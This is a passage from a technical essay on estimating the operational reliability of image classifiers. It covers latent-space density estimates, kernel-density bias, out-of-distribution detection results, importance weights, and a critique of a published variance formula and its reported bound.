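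Suppose the codes are one-dimensional and form two equal clusters, centred at −0.95 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.31. Together they have a mean of 0 and a variance of almost exactly 1, like the standard normal prior. The prior gives the cell from −0.1 to 0.1 a probability of 0.080, about 30 times the true value of 0.0027.

Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, report that the codes often have pockets, holes or clusters. They use a kernel density estimate of the codes during training to bring them closer to the prior. *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2019) instead leaves the codes as they are and fits a new density to them after training. Its plot of test-image codes from a VAE with two-dimensional codes, trained on MNIST, shows a clear mismatch with the prior. A flexible fitted density largely removed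 the mismatch and led to better generated images. The mismatch was also large in 16 dimensions, for every model compared.

This supports Zhao and colleagues' decision to fit a density to the codes. But better-looking images are only indirect evidence that the cell probabilities are accurate, because a density can avoid the holes and still give the wrong weights to rare conditions. A fitted density can also put too much probability in a hole if its bandwidth is too wide. With 1,000 codes from the two clusters above, the normal rule gives a bandwidth of 0.27, and the kernel estimate for the middle cell averages 0.014. That is much better than the prior's 0.080 but still five times the true value.

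The aggregate posterior is itself a kernel density estimate, with one kernel for every training image. An assessor could use it directly, but training sets the kernel widths to balance reconstruction against the KL term, which doesn't make them good bandwidths for estimating a profile.

Holes are not universal. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found none in ordinary VAEs for text, and observed them only after applying existing remedies for posterior collapse, in which the codes lose information about the inputs. The reason becomes clearer if we split the KL term, as *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* does:

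average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z).

The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much information a code contains about its image. In a complete collapse, every image's bump equals the prior, so both terms on the right are zero. The prior then gives exactly the right cell probabilities, but they are useless because a code contains no information about its image. A good match with the prior therefore doesn't prove that the latent space is good.

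Since neither term on the right can be negative, the KL term also limits the information in the codes. Dong and colleagues report a KL term of 1.73 for their underwater test images. If this is the total per image, a code drawn from the encoder's bump carries enough information to tell apart about e^1.73, or six, equally likely images. If it is an average over the 8 dimensions, the number of images is about a million. An assessor should find out which applies before treating latent cells as distinct operating conditions.

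### Do learned densities track familiarity?

A learned density can be higher for strange images than for familiar ones, which we might not expect if it described real use well. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports cases of this. Glow, a normalizing flow, was trained on CIFAR10's photographs of animals and vehicles, but its density was higher for SVHN's photographs of house numbers.

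CIFAR10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower number means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference of 1.075 adds up to about 3,300 bits. The typical density of a house number was therefore about 2^3,300 times that of a photograph of the kind the model had trained on. A flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothes. Two other kinds of model, VAEs and PixelCNNs, behaved the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR10 images a higher density than house numbers.

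A flow's log density is the sum of a latent term and a Jacobian term. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the latent term was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, but the Jacobian term outweighed it. House numbers still received the higher density in flows whose Jacobian is the same for every input, so the Jacobian cannot be the whole explanation. For those flows, they attribute the higher density to the two datasets' location and variance and the curvature of the model's density.

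Inputs can be rare near a point where the density is high. In a standard normal distribution with 16 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but only about 0.00000006 of the probability lies within a distance of 1 from it. Most of the probability lies at a distance of around 4, where the density is much lower but the volume is far larger. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this as an inherent limitation of using likelihood to detect unusual inputs, since a region can have a high density and still lie outside the set that contains almost all the probability. Images of house numbers could occupy such a region, so the results of Nalisnick and colleagues do not by themselves show that the flow's probabilities for regions were wrong.

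Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density would not be enough to detect anomalies reliably. An image is one of many possible representations of a scene, and an invertible change of representation preserves all its information. With unlimited data, whether a scene counts as unusual should therefore not depend on the representation, but its density does, because changing the representation rescales the density by a Jacobian factor. They show that, under weak conditions, every distribution has a change of coordinates that makes it uniform, so that all points have the same density. Other changes can completely reverse the order of the densities. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives a worked example in which a change of variables makes a density-based anomaly search fail.

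This argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that densities fail in the coordinates people use in practice. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) tested whether densities work better in a learned space than in pixels. They fitted a diffusion model to the internal features of a ResNet-18 image classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, and can also supply a density. They used a classifier rather than an autoencoder, and had no decoder.

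They scored each density by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Random guessing would score 50%. In the table, "near" means unfamiliar images that resemble the training set, and "far" means unfamiliar images that differ from it more.

| Score | CIFAR10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
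| Diffusion density | 87.3 / 91.7 | 76.2 / 79.4 | 52.2 / 63.8 |
| Single Gaussian | 69.2 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 67.2 | 70.9 / 77.2 |
| Kernel density | 59.6 / 60.8 | 55.3 / 55.3 | 50.7 / 50.8 |
| Best of six existing detectors | 90.6 / 93.5 | 81.1 / 82.9 | 83.7 / 93.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion density performed almost as well as the best detectors, so densities in a learned space can track how familiar an input is. On ImageNet-200 it did worse than a single Gaussian, and Järve and colleagues suggest the model may have been too small or poorly tuned. On CIFAR-100, they found that the densities of familiar test images had drifted away from those of the training images, possibly because of overfitting. A profile with the same fault would give too little weight to ordinary inputs that were not in the log.

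Kernel density estimation, which Zhao and colleagues use, performed close to chance on all three datasets. This is only weak evidence against their procedure, because a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features and a kernel estimate has little chance of working in that many dimensions. The result does show that moving from pixels to a latent space is not enough if the latent space is still large.

### Why detecting unusual inputs is a different test

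Järve and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by density gives the best possible AUROC if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the space. By the change-of-variables formula, inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates are generally not uniform in another, so assuming uniformity effectively chooses the coordinates. Their result is therefore compatible with Le Lan and Dinh's. Cell probabilities depend only on the inputs that occur in use, so they require no assumption about unfamiliar inputs.

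AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a density model gives each of the van's four light and weather cells a weight proportional to the square of its true probability. If the cells have equal volume, the model ranks them in the same order as the true probabilities would, so the AUROC is the same.

| Cell | True p_i | Squared and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70 | 0.913 |
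| Rainy day | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Clear night | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| Rainy night | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| **λ** | **0.0045** | **0.0015** |

The estimated failure probability falls to a third of its true value, while the detection score doesn't change. A poor detection score is also inconclusive, because a model can have perfect cell probabilities and still rank unusual inputs badly. To check the weights, an assessor has to compare them with how often inputs actually land in each cell.

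Being unusual is also different from being misclassified. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, then measured how far other images lay from the training data in each classifier's latent space. In the four classifiers they examined closely, between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without added noise were outliers, yet accuracy on them remained high. Fewer of the real radar images taken from similar angles were outliers (16% to 32%), but accuracy on them was lower. On real images taken from a much steeper angle, the classifier with the most outliers was also the most accurate.

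## Which weights are right when only some cells can be tested?

An assessor can rarely test more than a small share of the cells in a fine partition, however good her density estimate is. The right weight for each test result depends on how she chose the cells. If she takes them from a log that follows the operational profile, she doesn't need a density estimate.

### Averaging over the records

With counts as the estimates of the cell probabilities, the failure probability per demand is

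Σ (n_i/n) λ_i = (1/n) Σ λ_c(j).

The first sum runs over the cells and the second over the records, and c(j) is the cell that contains record j. The two sums are equal because a cell with three records, for example, appears once in the first with weight 3/n and three times in the second with weight 1/n each time. The assessor can therefore estimate the failure probability of the cell for each record in the log and average these estimates over the records. She has at most n cells to test, and if that is too many, she can test the cells of a random sample of records.

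The van's log of 100 signs, with no rainy nights, gives an estimate of 0.0026 this way, while the true λ is 0.0045. Another log might include four rainy nights and give an estimate that is too high. Since the expected value of n_i/n is p_i, the average estimate over all possible logs is exactly λ. Empty cells make a single estimate less precise but don't bias it, even when the missing mass is close to 1.

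The average is also more precise than ordinary testing for the same number of records. One test of one record scores 0 or 1, with a variance of λ(1−λ), or 0.0045 for the van. The failure probability of a random record's cell has a variance of Σ p_i λ_i² − λ², or 0.00019. If the assessor tests each record's cell thoroughly, she needs about one twenty-third as many records for the same precision. But she has to rely on her assumption about how inputs are distributed within a cell.

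The records should be new to the classifier, because cells around training images will probably look safer than the cells that new inputs fall in. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, a normally trained classifier got 0.5% of its MNIST training images wrong and 2.4% of the test images. For CIFAR10, the figures were 1.9% and 8.5%.

Zhao and colleagues regard plain averaging over the test set as an over-simplified version of their model. That seems harsh, since they also assume that the data represent the profile, and under that assumption the plain average has the right weights.

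### What a density adds

Kernel weights lead to a similar average. Let s_ij be the share of record j's bump that lies in cell i, so that the estimated probability p̂_i is the average of s_ij over the records. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

Σ p̂_i λ_i = (1/n) Σ_j (Σ_i s_ij λ_i).

The term in brackets is λ_i smoothed over the kernel's width. For a Gaussian bump, it is the average λ_i of the cells where record j would land if we added random noise with standard deviation h to it. Testing noisy copies of the records therefore gives the kernel estimate of λ without any cell probabilities, as it did for the driving scenarios. Copies that land outside the input space count as successes, which is the same edge loss as before.

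The harm from smoothing depends on the classifier as well as the density. Suppose h is 0.2, as on the unit square, and a classifier fails on half of the inputs within 0.01 of a straight class boundary and on no others. A record on the boundary contributes 0.5 to the plain average but 0.02 to the smoothed one. A record 0.2 away contributes nothing to the plain average and 0.012 to the smoothed one. These changes cancel if inputs spread evenly across the boundary, but not if they cluster on it or avoid it.

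The benefit of this blurring is that the density gives weight to cells without records. This steadies the estimate, but it helps only if the assessor can measure failures in those cells. Dong and colleagues label empty cells by majority vote. With two classes, the estimated failure probability of such a cell can therefore never exceed one half, and it is zero if the classifier is wrong about every input in the cell.

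Their results on three two-dimensional datasets may show this effect.

| Dataset | Test error | Equal-weight average | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge problem | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse synthetic data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |

If the test points follow the profile, the test error is also an estimate of λ, and the cell model's estimate is lower every time. Dong and colleagues take the low averages as a sign that the classifiers are robust. Hidden failures in empty cells would produce the same pattern, and would also explain why the gap is widest for the sparse data. Three datasets are too few to show which explanation is right, and blurring may contribute too. But the 97.5% upper bound that Dong and colleagues report for the Siemens problem is 0.0049, far below the test error of 0.018.

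The assessor can also use a density when the records don't follow the profile, if she first reweights them or adds images from a generative model, as Dong and colleagues suggest. Both methods require frequencies from another source, as the balanced set of road signs did.

### Testing only the most probable cells

When the budget is too small to test every cell, Zhao and colleagues rank the cells by estimated probability. The assessor tests the top k, with k chosen so that those cells hold a set share of the probability, such as 99%. For the remaining cells, she either assumes the worst case or uses the average failure rate of the tested ones.

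Let C be the total probability of the tested cells and L the sum of p_i λ_i over them. If the worst case is that the classifier always fails in an untested cell, then

λ ≤ L + (1 − C).

With C = 0.99, the untested cells add 0.01 to the bound. A classifier that fails on one input in 1,000 in the tested cells has L = 0.00099 and a bound of 0.011, which is 11 times its measured failure rate. Even a classifier that never fails in the tested cells has a bound of at least 0.01. To claim that λ is below 0.0001, the assessor would have to test cells that hold more than 99.99% of the probability.

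The average rule gives L + (1 − C)(L/C), which simplifies to L/C. This is the same as ignoring the untested cells and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1. It works if the classifier fails about as often in rare cells as in common ones. If the van's assessor tests every cell except rainy nights, C is 0.98 and L is 0.0025. The average rule then gives a λ of 0.0026 and the worst-case rule gives 0.0225, while the true value is 0.0045.

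A small random sample of the untested cells would do better than either rule. The assessor draws m of these cells with chances proportional to p_i, tests them, and multiplies their average failure probability by the total probability of the untested cells, 1 − C. Failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5. With C = 0.99 and m = 100, the standard error is at most 0.01 × 0.5/√100 = 0.0005, a twentieth of the worst-case allowance of 0.01. If the p_i come from a Gaussian kernel density, she can draw the cells by adding the kernel's noise to randomly chosen records and discarding any resulting point that lands in a tested cell.

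For MNIST, Zhao and colleagues tested 170,000 cells and estimated λ at 0.0365, against an equal-weight average of 0.1066. For CIFAR10, they tested 23,000 cells, and the figures were 0.2344 and 0.2381. They don't report how much of the probability the tested cells hold, and it may be very little. If they had assumed certain failure in the rest, λ would be at least 1 − C, the share outside the tested cells, so an estimate of 0.0365 would require the MNIST cells to hold at least 96%. Those cells lie in an eight-dimensional latent space. If 0.1 is the length of a cell's side, as the corresponding number is on the unit square, their total volume is 0.0017. That volume could hold at most about 0.000001 of the probability under the standard normal distribution, towards which training pushes the codes. Real codes form clusters, and an encoder may barely use some of its dimensions, so the true share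 could be much larger. But 96% would require an average density almost 900,000 times the standard normal's peak.

They more likely rescaled the weights of the tested cells, which is equivalent to using the average rule. In that case, 0.0365 describes the classifier only in the densest cells. The MNIST result is also a reason to distrust the average rule. Its λ is about a third of the equal-weight average, so the classifier fails less in the more probable cells. The untested cells are all less probable than the tested ones, so if the trend continues, their failure rate is higher than the average rule implies. CIFAR10 shows hardly any such trend.

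### Drawing norm balls at random

In the later version of the model, Dong and colleagues don't rank cells. They draw k of the norm balls around their decoded records at random, with replacement, and estimate the failure probability λ_i in each. With the latent density as the weight w, they then calculate

Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i.

They also assume that the records follow the profile, and under that assumption this formula counts the density twice. Common inputs already turn up more often among the drawn balls, and the weights then favour them again. If f is the profile's density and λ(x) the failure probability in the ball around x, a ball near x has a chance of selection proportional to f(x) and a weight of f(x). As k grows, the estimate approaches

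∫ f(x)² λ(x) dx / ∫ f(x)² dx,

an average with the squared density as its weight.

This objection comes from working through the formulas as printed, not from a published critique. The public code for the experiments may include a correction that the paper omits.

Take two regions of equal volume, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and failure rates of 0.01 and 0.2. The true λ is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. Among 1,000 records, about 900 come from the first region and 100 from the second. The density weights are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the first region gets 81 times the total weight of the second, when it should get nine times. The estimate is

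(0.81 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2)/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.012,

less than half the true value.

For large k, the error equals the covariance between w and λ_i over the records, divided by the average w. The estimate is too low if the classifier fails mostly on unusual inputs and too high if it fails mostly on common ones. It is right if the density is flat or uncorrelated with failures. Drawing more balls doesn't remove this error, so the estimates that Dong and colleagues plot against k can level off at the wrong value.

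The error can be larger in a latent space. Suppose the codes follow a standard normal distribution in eight dimensions, and the classifier fails on 10% of the inputs whose codes lie more than 2.83 from the centre and on no others. About 43% of codes lie that far out, so λ is 0.043. Squaring a normal density and rescaling it halves the variance, which leaves 4% of the weight beyond that distance, so the rule gives 0.004 instead of 0.043.

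For comparison, Dong and colleagues repeat the calculation with equal weights and present the result as the answer for a flat profile. However, they still draw the balls from the dataset, so the result is an average over the records. A true flat-profile average would need balls from all over the input space. If the data follow the profile, equal weights are correct. On MNIST, the density-weighted figure is much lower than the equal-weight one, which they attribute to a very uneven profile. The equal-weight figure is probably the better estimate of λ, apart from the separate problem of whether balls around decoded images represent real inputs.

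They also use the rule to compare ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from deliberately altered inputs. On MNIST and CIFAR10, adversarial training lowered both figures, so the improvement doesn't depend on which weights are right. When two classifiers are closer, the choice of weights could change which one looks better. For example, a second classifier with failure rates of 0.02 and 0.05 in the two regions above has a λ of 0.023, lower than the first one's 0.029. The rule gives 0.020 for the second and 0.012 for the first, so anyone using it would choose the first classifier despite its higher λ.

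### Dividing by the sampling density

The correct weight for a tested cell is

w(x) = f(x)/q(x),

where f is the profile's density and q is the density from which the assessor draws cells to test. Statisticians call this an importance weight. It works because q(x) × f(x)/q(x) = f(x), so the average of w(x)λ(x) over the draws is ∫ f(x)λ(x) dx, which is λ. The sampling must reach every region that the profile does, since no weight can make up for a region with no draws.

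| Source of the tested cells | Correct weight |
|---|---|
| A log that follows the profile | 1 |
| All cells, with equal chances | p_i |
| A balanced dataset that represents use within each class | π_k/q_k |
| A log from a different use | f(x)/q(x) |

Density weights are right when every cell has the same chance of being selected. Dong and colleagues describe the population as all the non-overlapping balls that cover the input space, but they sample from the balls around their records.

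The assessor can use the van's records for the freight lorry if she knows both profiles. She would expect the counts below from 1,000 van records.

| Cell | Van records | Lorry's p_i | Weight per record | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 700 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 100 |
| Rainy day | 200 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Clear night | 80 | 0.30 | 3.75 | 300 |
| Rainy night | 20 | 0.40 | 20.00 | 400 |

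These weights give the lorry's λ of 0.0441. If the cells had equal volumes and she weighted them by the lorry's density without dividing by the van's, she would get 0.0092. That would be wrong even with a perfect profile, because the weights would ignore how the cells were sampled.

The correct weights have a cost, because 20 rainy-night records now carry 40% of the total. Suppose the failure probabilities have variance s² and are unrelated to the weights. The weighted average then has a variance of s² Σw²/(Σw)², whereas k equally weighted draws would give s²/k. Setting the two equal shows that the sample is worth

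k_eff = (Σw)²/Σw²

equally weighted draws. For the lorry, this is 1,000²/9,339, or about 107. For the balanced set of 3,000 road signs, with class weights of 2.40, 0.54 and 0.06, it is 1,486. If the classifier fails mainly on roadworks signs, the balanced set is worth more than that, because it over-represents them. Near-copies reduce the effective size further, and k_eff doesn't allow for them.

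Choosing cells with equal probability is very wasteful by this measure. With standard normal codes and cells covering −3 to 3 in each dimension, 100,000 tested cells would count as about 1,500 in eight dimensions and about 22 in sixteen.

The variance formula that Dong and colleagues use doesn't include k_eff and divides the weighted variance of the λ_i by k − 1, as if every ball counted equally. For records with standard normal codes and the density as the weight, k_eff is 32% of k in eight dimensions and 10% in sixteen. If weights and failures are unrelated, the standard error should then be about 1.8 times the formula's value in eight dimensions and 3.2 times in sixteen. On MNIST, Dong and colleagues observed an oscillating variance and a loose upper bound and attributed both to uneven weights, but a bound based on k_eff would be even looser.

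A high k_eff does not guarantee that the sample is adequate, because it is calculated only from the records the assessor has. In the van's log of 100 signs without a rainy night, the largest weight is missing, and k_eff for the lorry is 28 instead of the 11 she would expect from the formula. She can check for this with the average weight, which should be close to 1 because the integral of q(x) × f(x)/q(x) is 1. In this log it is 0.64, which suggests that the sample has missed part of the profile. This check works only if the weights are on their true scale, because rescaling them to add up to a fixed total would hide the shortfall.

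Importance weights are most useful when an assessor has many unlabelled inputs from use but only a balanced dataset with labels. She can avoid fitting the two densities, f for use and q for the balanced dataset, by training a second classifier to tell the sets apart. With equal numbers from each, the ideal classifier gives an input x a probability of f(x)/(f(x) + q(x)) of coming from use, so the odds are f(x)/q(x), which is the weight she needs. Real classifiers can be badly calibrated, especially where one set has few inputs, and the weights are largest where the balanced dataset has few inputs relative to use.

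An assessor can also deliberately make q differ from f by testing more where she expects failures. Dong and colleagues cite a method by Guerriero and co-authors that selects test cases using other information about likely misclassifications and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The van's assessor could run half of her tests on rainy nights, weight each by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and learn much more about the cell that contributes most to λ.

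## How do errors in the cell probabilities change the failure figure?

Suppose the assessor knows every cell failure probability λ_i exactly, and only her weights are wrong. Her estimate, λ̂, is Σ p̂_i λ_i and the true figure is Σ p_i λ_i, so the error is

λ̂ − λ = Σ (p̂_i − p_i) λ_i.

An error in a cell's weight changes the failure figure in proportion to that cell's failure probability. An error in a cell where the classifier never fails has no direct effect, but it can change the figure indirectly. The estimated and true weights each sum to 1, so underestimating one cell's weight means overestimating the weight of others, where the classifier may fail.

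Because the weight errors add up to zero, the sum above equals m times their covariance with the failure probabilities across the m cells. If the weight errors and failure probabilities are uncorrelated, λ̂ is exactly right, however wrong the individual weights are. The error in λ̂ is large when the weights are wrong in the same direction in the cells where the classifier fails most. Here are two wrong profiles for the delivery van.

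| Cell | λ_i | True p_i | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Rainy day | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Clear night | 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Rainy night | 0.100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| **λ** | | **0.0045** | **0.0045** | **0.0035** |

Profile A nearly halves the share of rainy days and raises the share of clear nights by half, but its estimate of λ is still correct because the excess on clear days and clear nights adds 0.00045 and the shortfall on rainy days subtracts the same amount. Profile B moves only 0.01 of the total probability from rainy nights to clear days, but this lowers the estimate by 22%. A logger that loses half of its rainy-night inputs produces almost exactly this profile.

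The errors in profile A cancel by coincidence, but with many cells, independent errors also tend to cancel. Suppose a classifier always fails in 100 of 10,000 equally likely cells and never in the rest, so that λ is 0.01. If each weight is typically off by 50%, independently of the others, the errors in the failing cells mostly cancel and λ̂ is typically off by about 5%. But if the failing cells all show rainy nights and the log has too few rainy nights, their weights could all be 50% too low, which would make λ̂ 50% too low as well.

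### How large can the error be?

Let D be the total variation distance between the estimated and the true weights. The cells with too much weight have a total excess of D, and the cells with too little have a total shortfall of D. The worst case puts the whole excess where the classifier fails most and the whole shortfall where it fails least, or the other way round. Therefore

|λ̂ − λ| ≤ D × (largest λ_i − smallest λ_i).

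For the van, the spread of the λ_i is 0.099. Profile B has a D of 0.01, and its error of 0.00099 equals the limit. Profile A has a D of 0.09, so its limit is 0.0089, but its error is zero.

Dividing the space more finely usually widens the spread. If the classifier fails throughout one cell and nowhere in another, the spread is 1 and the limit is D. Even a distance of 1% then allows an error a hundred times the size of a 0.0001 target. A classifier with a true λ of 0.0101 could appear to meet that target if the profile shifted 1% of the total probability from failing cells to safe ones.

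To keep the worst-case error to a tenth of that target, D would have to be 0.00001 or less. With only 100 equally likely cells, counting takes about 158,000 independent records to reduce the average D to 0.01, and about 158 billion to reduce it to 0.00001.

A limit on the relative errors is much more useful. Suppose every weight is right within a factor c, so that p̂_i lies between p_i/c and c p_i. Multiplying by λ_i, which is never negative, and adding up the cells gives

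λ/c ≤ λ̂ ≤ cλ.

With c = 1.1, an estimate of 0.0001 means that the true λ is at most 0.00011. Weights that meet this condition can have a D of up to 0.048, almost five times the 1% that could hide a hundredfold excess of failures. The condition protects the assessor because it requires the weights of rare cells to be as accurate, relative to their size, as those of common cells.

This condition is hard to meet. It only has to hold in the cells where the classifier can fail, but the assessor seldom knows in advance which cells those are. If any of those cells has a count of zero, the condition cannot hold for any c. A kernel estimate gives every cell some weight, but it can be very wrong in the tails. For the Gaussian cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1, a bandwidth of 0.2 makes the weight about 120 times too high at a distance of 0.4 from the centre.

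### Random error in counted weights

These limits describe the worst case. The typical error of count weights is far smaller and easy to derive. With known λ_i, λ̂ is the average, over the records, of the failure probability of each record's cell. It is therefore the mean of n independent draws, and

Var(λ̂) = Var(λ_i)/n, where Var(λ_i) = Σ p_i λ_i² − λ².

The number of cells doesn't appear in this formula. For the van and 10,000 independent records, the standard error is 0.00014, or 3% of λ. Finer cells can raise Var(λ_i), but it cannot exceed λ(1−λ), the variance of a single pass-or-fail test, because each λ_i lies between 0 and 1 and so λ_i² is never more than λ_i. Even with a billion cells, the van's standard error would be at most 0.00067, or 15% of λ.

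The invented log B, with 10,000 inputs in 10^8 cells, had about 90% of the probability in empty cells. Its D is therefore at least about 0.90, which makes the total variation limit useless. Yet if λ is 0.01, the standard error of λ̂ is at most 0.001. Nearly every weight is badly wrong, but the errors are random with respect to failures. Failing cells that happened to receive a record get far too much weight, which on average makes up for the failing cells that got none.

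Small targets still need a lot of data. In the worst case the relative standard error is about 1/√(nλ), so estimating a λ of 0.0001 to within 10% takes a million independent records. The formula also assumes the λ_i are known, but the assessor has to measure them in every occupied cell.

### Systematic error in smoothed weights

A kernel estimate has less random error than counting, but it adds a bias. On average it returns f_h, the true density f blurred by the width of the bump. With small cells and no loss at the edges, the bias in λ is

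∫ (f_h(x) − f(x)) λ(x) dx,

where λ(x) is the failure probability of the cell that contains x. If all the failures lie in one spot, small compared with both the bandwidth and the features of f, the average estimate is simply λ multiplied by f_h/f at that spot.

Suppose a classifier fails on every input within 0.02 of the centre of the same Gaussian cluster, and on no others. A disc of radius r around the centre has probability 1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²)), so with r = 0.02 and σ = 0.1 the failure probability is 0.0198. Blurring with h = 0.2 raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.05, which lowers the calculated failure probability to 0.0040.

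| Weights | True λ | Average estimate | Standard error, 1,000 records | Standard error, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.0198 | 0.0198 | 0.0044 | 0.00044 |
| Kernel, h = 0.2 | 0.0198 | 0.0040 | 0.00003 | 0.000003 |

The kernel estimate is a fifth of the true value in almost every sample, whether the sample has 1,000 records or 100,000. It still looks much more trustworthy than the count estimate because it varies about 170 times less from one sample to the next.

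The problem is the bandwidth, not kernel estimation itself. For 1,000 records from this cluster, the normal rule gives a bandwidth h of 0.032. With that bandwidth, the estimate averages 0.0180 with a standard error of 0.0012. Its typical error, including bias, is 0.0021, about half that of counting.

The bias has the opposite sign in the tails. If the failing disc lies 0.4 from the centre, the true λ is about 0.000007, well below a target of 0.0001. The kernel estimate with h = 0.2 averages 0.0008, so the assessor would reject a classifier that meets the target.

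If the estimated density f̂ is within b of the true density f at every point, the error in λ is at most b ∫ λ(x) dx. On the unit square, this integral is the unweighted average of the cell failure probabilities. That average was 0.0030 on the Siemens problem, so if the density were off by at most 0.5 everywhere, the error in λ would be at most 0.0015.

Cheng and Chen (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Debiased Estimator*, construct bands of this kind by bootstrapping a bias-corrected kernel estimate. They find that the usual bandwidth is narrow enough for the corrected estimate, so the assessor doesn't need to choose a special one. The method still assumes a smooth density and needs a sensible starting bandwidth.

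### The variance formula and its independence assumption

Zhao and colleagues want an upper bound on λ that allows for errors in both the weights and the failure probabilities. They assume that all the p_i and λ_i are independent unknown quantities. The variance of a product of two independent quantities has a simple form, and adding it up over the cells gives

V = Σ ( E[λ_i]² Var(p_i) + E[p_i]² Var(λ_i) + Var(p_i) Var(λ_i) ).

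The first term comes from errors in the weights, the second from errors in the failure probabilities, and the third from the two together. Treating the estimate of λ as roughly normal gives an upper bound of E[λ] + z√V, with z = 1.96 for a 97.5% bound.

It is reasonable to treat the sampling errors in the λ_i as independent, because each cell gets its own random test inputs. The errors in the p_i cannot be independent, because the p_i must add up to 1, so if one is too high, the others are too low in total.

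With count weights, the covariance between two cells is −p_i p_j/n, and leaving it out makes the variance too large. For the van and 10,000 records, the first term of the formula alone gives a standard deviation of 0.000144, when the correct value is 0.000139. The error is this small only because the sum uses failure probabilities. The probability of success, 1 − λ, must have exactly the same variance as λ, but using the success probabilities 1 − λ_i in the first term gives a standard deviation of 0.0068, about 47 times the 0.000144 obtained with failure probabilities.

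Some earlier reliability models kept the covariances. In *Software Reliability Estimation under Uncertainty*, Goševa-Popstojanova and Kamavaram describe a program as components that pass control to one another. The operational profile determines how often each component passes control to each of the others, and the probabilities of the different exits from any one component add up to 1. Their variance formula therefore includes a covariance for every pair of exits from the same component. They also cite a 1996 paper in which T. Adams had already recognised that, for a partitioned input space, both the weights and the reliabilities are uncertain.

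One test of the method used a European Space Agency program of almost 10,000 lines of C with three components. In one faulty version, the first component passes control to the second with a probability of about 0.59, and otherwise the program ends. Uncertainty in the profile accounted for 9% of the variance of the system's reliability. Treating the two exits from the first component as independent would have made the profile's contribution about 60 times larger. The profile's share of the variance was 4% in an example with ten components and 45% in a hypothetical program that often went round a loop, so an assessor can't assume that errors in the profile are unimportant.

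### Errors that neighbouring cells share

Kernel weights have a second kind of dependence, which is more serious because it makes the formula's variance too small. Each bump covers thousands of cells, so if a region gets a few more records than expected, the weights of all the cells there rise together.

On the grid of the Siemens problem, take a patch of 50 by 50 cells, which is one bandwidth on a side. Suppose all 2,500 cells have the same failure probability q, and the classifier never fails outside the patch. Let s be the standard error of each cell's weight. If the errors were independent, their variances would add up to 2,500 q²s², for a standard deviation of

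√2,500 × q s = 50 q s.

If the errors are perfectly correlated, they add directly, and the standard deviation is 2,500 q s, which is 50 times what the formula gives.

Real kernel errors come close to this. Where the density is nearly flat and the bandwidth is small compared with the whole space, the correlation between the estimates at two points a distance r apart is about exp(−r²/(4h²)). Its average over all pairs of cells in the patch is 0.92, which gives a factor of √(2,500 × 0.92) = 48. On the unit square, a bandwidth of 0.2 is not small, and extra records in the patch noticeably reduce the number left for the rest of the square, so the factor for uniform data is about 46. With 1,000 records and q = 0.1, λ is 0.004. The formula gives a standard deviation due to the weights of 0.0000026, but the correct figure is 0.00012.

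A finer grid makes the formula worse. Halving the side of each cell gives four times as many cells, each with a quarter of the standard error. The true standard deviation of λ̂ stays the same, but the formula's estimate of it halves. An assessor could therefore make the weights seem as certain as she liked by using smaller cells, without collecting any new records.

The bootstrap that Zhao and colleagues already use could give the correct variance of λ̂ with almost no extra computation. The assessor would compute λ̂ from the whole resampled density in each round, then take the variance of those values across rounds. This includes all the covariances between weights but still omits the smoothing bias.

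Zhao and colleagues defend the independence assumption as a first approximation. Dong and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify in practice, but adopted it largely to keep the mathematics tractable. They note that other reliability models built on partitions also assume independence. They still expect the model to be useful, and suggest that Bayesian estimators with joint priors might relax the assumption.

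Neglecting the covariances is a fair "first approximation" for the van, which has four cells and counted weights, but not for kernel weights on a fine grid. There the covariances can be more than 99.9% of the variance due to the weights, as they are in the patch. A joint prior would also have to be chosen with care, because the standard one for cell probabilities, the Dirichlet distribution, makes every pair of cells negatively correlated, whereas errors in neighbouring kernel weights are in the same direction.

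### The reported bound on the unit square

For the Siemens problem, Zhao and colleagues report a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. These don't fit together. The square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the stated formula gives

0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002 = 0.0088.

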